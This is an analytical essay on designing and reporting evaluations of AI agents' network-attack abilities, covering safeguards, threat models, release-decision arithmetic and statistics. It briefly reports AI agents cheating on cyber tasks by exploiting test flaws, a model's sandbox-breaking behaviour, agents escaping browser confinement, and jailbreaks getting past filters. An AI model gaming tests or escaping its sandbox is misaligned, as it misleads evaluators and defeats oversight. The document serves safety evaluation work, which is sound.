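Lukošiūtė and Swanda also warned that the risk would rise considerably if powerful attack automation became openly available. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open-weight release, finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's "moderate" rating therefore can't be applied to current agents. Their distinction between capability and risk still holds, because it doesn't depend on models being weak.

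*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, similarly argues that how much a model helps attackers depends on what they already have. A model might supply the last skill that an organised criminal group lacks but be of little use to someone who lacks several other things. CSIS therefore recommends measuring uplift for particular kinds of attacker, which a test of an agent working alone can't do.

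*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to turn these considerations into an estimate. In simplified form, the expected yearly loss is

L = N × a × s × H

where a is the number of attacks that each attacker makes per year, and N, s and H mean the same as in the earlier estimate of added harm. Experts first estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how AI changes them, using benchmark scores as part of the evidence.

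A model that doubles s doubles the expected loss. A model that leaves s unchanged but halves the labour per attack also doubles the expected loss if attackers respond by making twice as many attacks. A capability test could miss this second effect completely, so considering realistic use can raise an estimate of risk as well as lower it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied this approach to several attack scenarios. It estimated that the best AI at the time increased expected losses in nearly all of them, with no clear link between the attacker's skill and the size of the increase. These estimates are rough because they rely on expert judgement and on language models imitating experts, and they predate the large improvements in AI in 2026.

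The main objection to testing only realistic conditions is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. Broad capability tests can provide an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework probably misses important factors, but reply that researchers have limited time and need some way to set priorities. Their own rating quickly went out of date, which strengthens the objection.

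### What turning safeguards off measures

Turning safeguards off measures the underlying model instead of the product the public can use. The difference can be large. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, examined twelve models and found that providers silently filtered at rates from 0% to 78.6%. It points out that a stricter filter can improve a product's safety score without making the model less capable. The provider can also loosen the filter later, or apply different filters to different customers.

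Anthropic sells one underlying model in several forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that Fable's filters block penetration testing and exploit creation. When the filters block a cybersecurity request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers it.

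A test of Fable with its safeguards on would therefore measure two models and a filter together. It would show what a member of the public can get from Fable, but not how good the newer model is at attacking networks.

The level of access a test gives affects how models compare. In a joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI turned off the system-level safeguards of the closed US models. The strongest of those models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, against 17 for Kimi K3. These scores rank the models by ability, but not by how much the public products would help a criminal, because the US products have safeguards on and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal who can't get past the US companies' filters might do better with Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

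What to test depends on who will have the model and in what form:

| Who has the model | What to test |
|---|---|
| A member of the public using a hosted product | The product with safeguards on, including serious attempts to get around them |
| Anyone who downloads open weights | The model with safeguards off and, if attackers could afford it, retrained for attacks |
| A thief who has stolen the weights | The same as for open weights, with the thief's budget |
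| An organisation that the developer has vetted | The version it receives, with only the safeguards that remain |
| A customer of a product with one fixed purpose | The finished product with its own tools |

The last row can apply to a very capable model. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the vetting programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. This gives them access to the model's skill at finding flaws, but through a much narrower interface than a vetted organisation has.

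When only vetted users get access, safety depends mostly on the vetting. Under OpenAI's framework, a developer has to provide evidence that these users won't use their access to cause severe harm, and a capability test can't show that. A criminal could also steal a vetted organisation's account, and OpenAI says it can't rely on vetted access alone.

OpenAI first tests a model's capability, then separately assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for the planned release. This avoids the main weakness of testing only the product, which is that a score of zero could mean either that the model is harmless or that a filter is blocking a dangerous ability.

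### One release decision

Suppose a developer has run a new model against a simulated company, with 50 attempts under each of four conditions:

| | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow interface | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Full machine access | 0 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The model succeeds only with full machine access and no safeguards. Advocates of maximum access would emphasize its 40% success rate under those conditions, while advocates of realistic access would point out that the public product never succeeded.

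An attacker can easily give the model full machine access, because anyone who can connect it to their own software can give it a virtual machine. The developer could prevent this only by selling the model inside a product that doesn't accept outside tools. Removing the safeguards is harder, as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers.

If the developer publishes the weights, attackers get both conditions, and the 40% is the relevant result. If it offers only a fixed product with a narrow interface, the relevant result is 0 of 50, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. It is harder to decide which result applies to a hosted model that users can connect to their own tools.

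Suppose criminals would attempt 200 attacks a year with the hosted model, none of which could succeed without it. A fraction q of the attacks gets past the safeguards, 40% of those succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected yearly loss is then 200 × q × 0.4 × $5 million, or $400 million × q. Suppose also that defenders using the model would prevent $60 million of damage a year.

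Release does more good than harm if q, the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, is below 15%. The expected loss is $20 million at 5%, but rises to $320 million if somebody publishes a reliable jailbreak and q reaches 80%. The developer therefore needs the maximum-access test to learn that the success rate behind the safeguards is 40%, and a realistic test of the safeguards to estimate q. If it ran only the maximum-access test, it might assume that q is 1 and never release the model, and the realistic test alone wouldn't show how much harm could follow if the filter failed.

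The answer also depends on what other models are available. If criminals could already succeed 35% of the time with a free model, the new one would add only 5 percentage points, and the extra loss would be at most $50 million a year. The benefit to defenders would also shrink, since they could use the free model too. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's.

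### Which mistake costs more

People who agree on all the test results can still disagree about release because they weigh the two possible mistakes differently. Let p be the probability that releasing the model would be seriously harmful, D the cost of releasing it if so, and F the cost of withholding it if it would have been safe. Withholding is the better choice when

p > F / (F + D)

If a harmful release is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should withhold the model when p, the probability that release would be harmful, is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Two people who both put p at 5% would make opposite decisions if one used the first ratio and the other used the second, and more testing would bring them to agree only if it moved p above 10% or below 1%.

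Unnecessary delay does harm in cybersecurity. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws in the Firefox browser. Without the model, some of those flaws would have stayed open longer.

How much damage a harmful release does depends heavily on whether the developer can reverse it. With a hosted model, the developer can add a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or close accounts. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The argument for testing with maximum access is therefore strongest before an open-weight release.

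The other disagreement is about who will get which access, and how soon. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. At the time, Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations. By August, UK AISI and CAISI had reported that Kimi K3 could also finish it, though less reliably. If a developer had discounted this ability because ordinary criminals couldn't get such a model, that reasoning would have held for about four months.

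The gap was wider for developing exploits. In tests on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the strongest models managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, an average of 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did. In August 2026, evaluators could still reasonably assume that a criminal limited to open-weight models could not do this, at least without a better scaffold or further training.

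## How can a test be designed and reported so that its result is read correctly?

In the hypothetical release decision, the developer had tested its model under every combination of interface and safeguards, which is called a crossed design. If an evaluation reports only one combination, readers cannot tell how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the conditions.

### Crossing the interface with the starting position

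The same design can separate the effect of the interface from that of the starting position. The evaluator runs the agent under all four combinations of interface and starting position, keeping the model version, network, defences and budget fixed. Each run needs a fresh copy of the network, because an agent can build on what an earlier one left behind, as Sperisen and colleagues saw. Alternating between the conditions also helps prevent a change in the model's service partway through the test from affecting only one of them.

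Here are invented results for a model that uses either a shell or a high-level action layer:

| | Shell | Action layer | Effect of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts outside | 4 of 40 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 0 points |
| Starts inside | 12 of 40 (30%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | +50 points |
| Effect of starting inside | +20 points | +70 points | |

The layer adds nothing from outside and 50 percentage points from inside, so its average effect of 25 points is wrong for both positions. The difference between the two effects, 50 − 0 = 50 points, is called the interaction. The bottom row gives the same number, 70 − 20 = 50.

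An evaluator who started from the shell outside the network and changed one thing at a time would miss the interaction. Adding the layer would appear to have no effect, and starting inside the network would appear to add 20 points, so the evaluator would expect the two together to reach 30% instead of 80%.

The layer doesn't help from outside, probably because it makes the network harder to enter, which cancels out the benefit of making the attack easier to finish. Dividing each outside rate in the table by the inside rate below it gives a rough chance of getting in, which is 33% with the shell and 12.5% with the layer. The layer may make entry harder because it has no good function for breaking into a public website.

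AISI's planned version of Zero Energy, with its two starting positions, would provide half of such a table. Other published tests change two things at once. The two scenarios in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) run on the same range, but one starts at a workstation with few privileges and the other starts on a different machine with administrator rights. The scenarios also require different sequences of steps, so a difference in scores could come from the privileges or from the task.

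McFadyen and colleagues tested every combination of six models, five non-cyber benchmarks and two kinds of feedback. On a set of very hard academic questions, letting models answer repeatedly raised the score by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. This feedback had no significant effect on success on three of the other benchmarks. The two cyber benchmarks had only one feedback condition, so the experiment can't show how much feedback matters there.

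### How much a few runs can establish

An exact 95% interval contains the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If the true rate were at the lower end of the interval, a result at least this good would happen only 2.5% of the time. A result this bad or worse would be equally rare if the true rate were at the upper end.

For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end is the rate p for which p^12 = 0.025, or about 74%. The upper end is 100%, because an agent that never fails would produce the same result. For 2 successes in 5 runs, as in Sonnet 4.5's shell trials, the interval is far wider:

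| Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| 20 of 40 | 34% to 66% |
| 200 of 400 | 45% to 55% |

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many runs.

Two agents can differ in success rate even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose one agent succeeds in 2 of 5 runs and another in 12 of 12 on the same network. Their intervals overlap between 74% and 85%. But if the agents had the same success rate, three failures in 17 runs would all fall among the first agent's five only about 1.5% of the time, so the second agent is probably better.

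Interactions are harder to measure because they combine the uncertainty of four results. In the invented table, the approximate 95% interval for the 50-point interaction is 27 to 73 points. With the same percentages but only 10 runs per condition, it would be 4 to 96 points, and the evaluator could conclude little more than that the layer probably helps more from inside.

Uncertainty about the success rate also makes the cost of an attack uncertain. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. If an agent costs $168 per run and succeeds 10% of the time, an attacker would expect to pay $1,680 per success. But 1 success in 10 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.25% to 45%, so the expected cost per success could be from about $380 to $66,000.

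### Many runs on one network

These intervals apply only to the tested network. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of all company networks and never on the other half. Twelve successes in twelve runs on one network would show only that this network is in the vulnerable half. The agent's chance of success on another company's network would still be 50%, well below the interval's lower bound of 74%.

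More runs on the same network can't fix this. If an evaluator tests k networks with n runs on each, the variance of the average score is

τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

where τ is how much the true success rate varies between networks (its standard deviation) and σ² is the average variance of a single run on a given network. Increasing n shrinks only the second term. Suppose the average success rate is 50% and τ is 30 percentage points, which makes σ² equal to 0.16. An evaluator with 40 runs could use them in these ways:

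| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 network, 40 runs | 31 points |
| 10 networks, 4 runs each | 11 points |
| 40 networks, 1 run each | 8 points |

One run per network gives the best estimate of the average but doesn't show how reliably the agent succeeds on any particular network. A few runs on each of several networks provide some evidence about both.

CAISI's statistical guidance, NIST AI 800-3, makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on similar questions outside it. It recommends a type of statistical model that can separate the sources of variation and estimate each question's difficulty. CAISI tried this with 22 language models on three ordinary benchmarks. A test that uses a single cyber range can't estimate how much results vary between networks, because it has data from only one.

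Incalmo's 37 successes on 40 networks are better evidence of breadth. Treating each network as one observation gives an interval of about 80% to 98% for the success rate. But a program generated 30 of the networks, and none had defenders, so the interval applies to similar networks, not to company networks in general.

### Finding the skill that is missing

Even a precise success rate doesn't show why an agent fails. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a benchmark that tries to separate skill at individual tasks from the ability to combine them. Its designers study real incidents and turn the attackers' decisions into attack trees, which map the possible routes and what each step requires. They then build new networks where these routes exist, with monitoring tools and simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive. The benchmark has three levels:

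| Level | What the agent has to do | What the level leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Perform one action, such as adapting a piece of code | Putting actions in order and adapting to problems |
| Path | Follow one branch of the attack tree | The rest of the operation |
| Campaign | Carry out a full attack with several possible routes | Physical access and the full complexity of a real company |

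An agent that succeeds at tasks but fails on paths probably has trouble linking actions. One that succeeds on paths but fails on campaigns may have trouble choosing between routes or recovering from a dead end.

Irregular's results for two OpenAI models illustrate the first pattern and how quickly it can change. In *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% on network tasks and 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but completed no CyScenarioBench scenarios. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the later model scored 98% and 91% on these kinds of task and completed 7 of 11 scenarios. The tasks came from a separate suite, so they weren't necessarily steps in the scenarios. Testing the same steps alone and in sequence would show more clearly whether models have trouble combining them.

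"Solved 7 of 11" means that GPT-5.6 Sol solved each of the seven scenarios at least once. Its average success rate across attempts was 28%. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, the model succeeded in about 44% of its attempts at the seven it solved. McFadyen and colleagues use a stricter rule, counting a task as solved only if the model succeeds in at least two of five runs. A model with a 10% chance of success per run would pass 41% of the time if one success in five runs were enough, but only 8% of the time if two were required.

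Irregular's tests also differ in their number of scenarios. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13, while leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations. The closed models are almost certainly ahead, but how far ahead is uncertain unless Irregular also reports scores on the scenarios common to all the tests.

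### Partial credit and the difficulty of each step

Partial credit shows how far an agent got before it failed. On a range with planted weaknesses, the evaluator can check for each expected step. This is harder on real software, where nobody knows the route in advance. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes how Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses tripwires instead. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If that name turns up in the reasoning of an agent that should be confined to the browser, the agent has probably escaped the browser, even if it never finishes the attack.

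Scoring an agent on intermediate steps is different from telling it what those steps are. Cybench reports success with and without guidance on the subtasks, as well as the share of subtasks solved. An agent given this guidance has less planning to do, so the guided score represents an attacker with more information.

Counting steps also treats easy and hard ones alike. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes scoring the difficulty of each step before any model attempts the scenario. Reviewers rate five skills, usually from 0 to 10 by the standards of human experts: finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, reconnaissance, avoiding detection, and social engineering. They combine the ratings c₁ to c₅ as follows:

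step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

A step's score depends mostly on the hardest skill it requires. For example, a step rated 3.0 for exploitation, 1.9 for avoiding detection, and zero for every other skill scores 3.2. Reviewers rate planning once for the whole scenario because it's hard to assign to any one step.

In Irregular's worked example, based on a Russian espionage group's methods, moving to a second machine has a weight of 3.4 and collecting data there has a weight of 0.8. An agent that fails to reach the second machine lacks a different skill from one that reaches it and is then caught. The weights depend on human judgement, and a step that is hard for people may be easy for an AI agent.

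### Several budgets from the same runs

An evaluator can test several token budgets with one set of runs, capped at the largest budget, and read the scores at smaller budgets from a curve like the ones McFadyen and colleagues plotted. Suppose five runs are capped at 50 million tokens. Four succeed, after 2, 6, 9 and 30 million tokens, and one fails. The score is 20% at 5 million tokens, 60% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million. This method assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under a smaller cap, which may not be true if it is told its budget and plans around it.

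McFadyen and colleagues note that the small-budget end of this curve shows what attackers with few resources could do, while the large-budget end shows what a well-funded group could achieve.

A report that a model's performance levelled off should also give the score at which it did, because the model may have reached the limit of its ability or may have little of the task left to complete. On The Last Ones, both Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview stopped improving before the cap. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability at a low score, while Mythos Preview already completed most of the steps.

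### What a report has to state

A reader needs twelve facts to work out which threat model a test represents. The table lists them and fills them in for Irregular's CyScenarioBench test of GPT-5.3-Codex:

| Item | What the reader needs to know | What Irregular states |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The scaffold and the actions it allows | Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent |
| Installed tools | The programs available at the start | A web search tool; **others missing** |
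| Privileges | The agent's rights on its own machine | **Missing** |
| Network | What the agent can reach outside the test | Web search; **other access missing** |
| Starting access | Its position and credentials on the target | **Missing** |
| Information given | Instructions, hints and source code | **Missing** |
| Safeguards | Which refusals and filters were active | **Missing** |
| Defences | Protections, and whether anyone responds | Monitoring tools, in the general description of the benchmark; **details missing** |
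| Budget | Tokens, time or actions per run | 1,000 tool calls at a very high reasoning setting |
| Attempts | Runs per task and how the score combines them | **Missing** |
| Human help | What a person did during the run | None; the agent ran autonomously |
| Known faults | Errors in the test and their likely effect | **Missing** |

The missing items affect what the score of zero means. If the safeguards were on, some failures could have been refusals. If the agent started outside the network, it might have lacked only the ability to get in, although Irregular says that it often identified plausible ways in and then failed to maintain a coherent plan over several stages. The report also omits the number of scenarios, so a reader can't calculate an uncertainty interval for the score.

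Irregular concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was similar to two earlier models, but it ran GPT-5.3-Codex with Codex CLI and the earlier models with its own scaffold. A better model with a worse scaffold could have produced the same result. Running all three models with both scaffolds would have shown whether the scaffold affected the comparison.

The GPT-5.6 Sol report fills some of these gaps. It says the test didn't include the cyber safeguards used in the deployed product, and it gives the average success rate as well as the number of scenarios solved. But it leaves out the scaffold, budget, number of attempts and starting access for CyScenarioBench.

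Evaluators must also report how they checked that successes were genuine. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cyber tasks. Under the ordinary prompt, excluding passes that involved cheating lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. OpenAI gives a similar example from METR, an independent evaluator that measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to 6 when METR stopped counting successes that exploited flaws in the tests.

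### How the list compares with published guidance

OpenAI's guidance covers most of the items about the agent. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the model, scaffold, tools, safeguards, budget and attempts, as well as their checks for cheating, refusals and broken tasks. Evaluators should also state whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing models, or testing safeguards. Each purpose needs a different set-up. For instance, a shared scaffold suits a comparison but may understate what the best model can do.

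The guidance is less specific about the target. It calls for enough detail to understand the tasks but doesn't list starting access or defences separately, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still not report whether the agent began inside the network.

The 2026 series from CSIS focuses on the attacker. It recommends stating the harmful outcome, what the attacker already has, which bottleneck the model weakens, and how much faster, larger, more reliable or harder to detect the attack becomes. It also recommends stating what human help the attacker still needs and whether defenders could use the same ability. These details help connect a score to a risk but don't specify the interface or the budget, so CSIS and OpenAI complement each other.

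In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES's own guidance does not cover agent tests, so NAAIMES refers evaluators to the NIST draft and other sources for help with scaffolds and sandboxes.

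The NIST draft is voluntary and covers language models and agents in general, so cyber evaluators still have to specify the attacker's position and the target's defences. In August, NIST released another draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests. This method suits cyber evaluations better than a single standard test would, because different attackers require different test conditions.

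### What fuller tests cost

The hypothetical crossed design has 160 runs. If each cost as much as the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the total would be about $27,000. If each took the median time of 15.4 hours, running them one after another would take more than 100 days. Running them in parallel is faster but requires more copies of the network. An evaluator can save money by leaving out combinations that no attacker in the threat model could have, or by doing fewer runs and accepting a wider interval.

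Building more networks usually takes more work than repeating runs on one. Irregular took six months to build FrontierCyber, and AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. Generating networks with a program, as Incalmo's researchers did, takes much less work, but the networks may share weaknesses. Real software changes after the test, so Irregular ties each FrontierCyber evaluation to a dated snapshot of the systems, settings and scoring rules. Scores are comparable only within the same snapshot, so testing on a newer version means running the older models again.

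Publishing a scenario in full lets other researchers check it, but it also lets future models learn the answers. Qazinform reports that code GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined in a separate test on open-source code. Irregular keeps its CyScenarioBench scenarios private to prevent models from learning the answers, so outsiders have to trust its description of them.

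Some results would also help attackers directly. For example, Irregular withheld technical details of the zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol found, because some may still be present in products in use. A less obvious risk is that a crossed comparison can show criminals which scaffold works best. CSIS recommends disclosing enough about methods and limitations for an audit, but not instructions that would enable misuse.

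Most of the twelve items don't require a difficult compromise. For example, an evaluator can keep the scenario and exploits private and still report that the agent had a shell with administrator rights, started inside the network without credentials, and made ten attempts with safeguards off.
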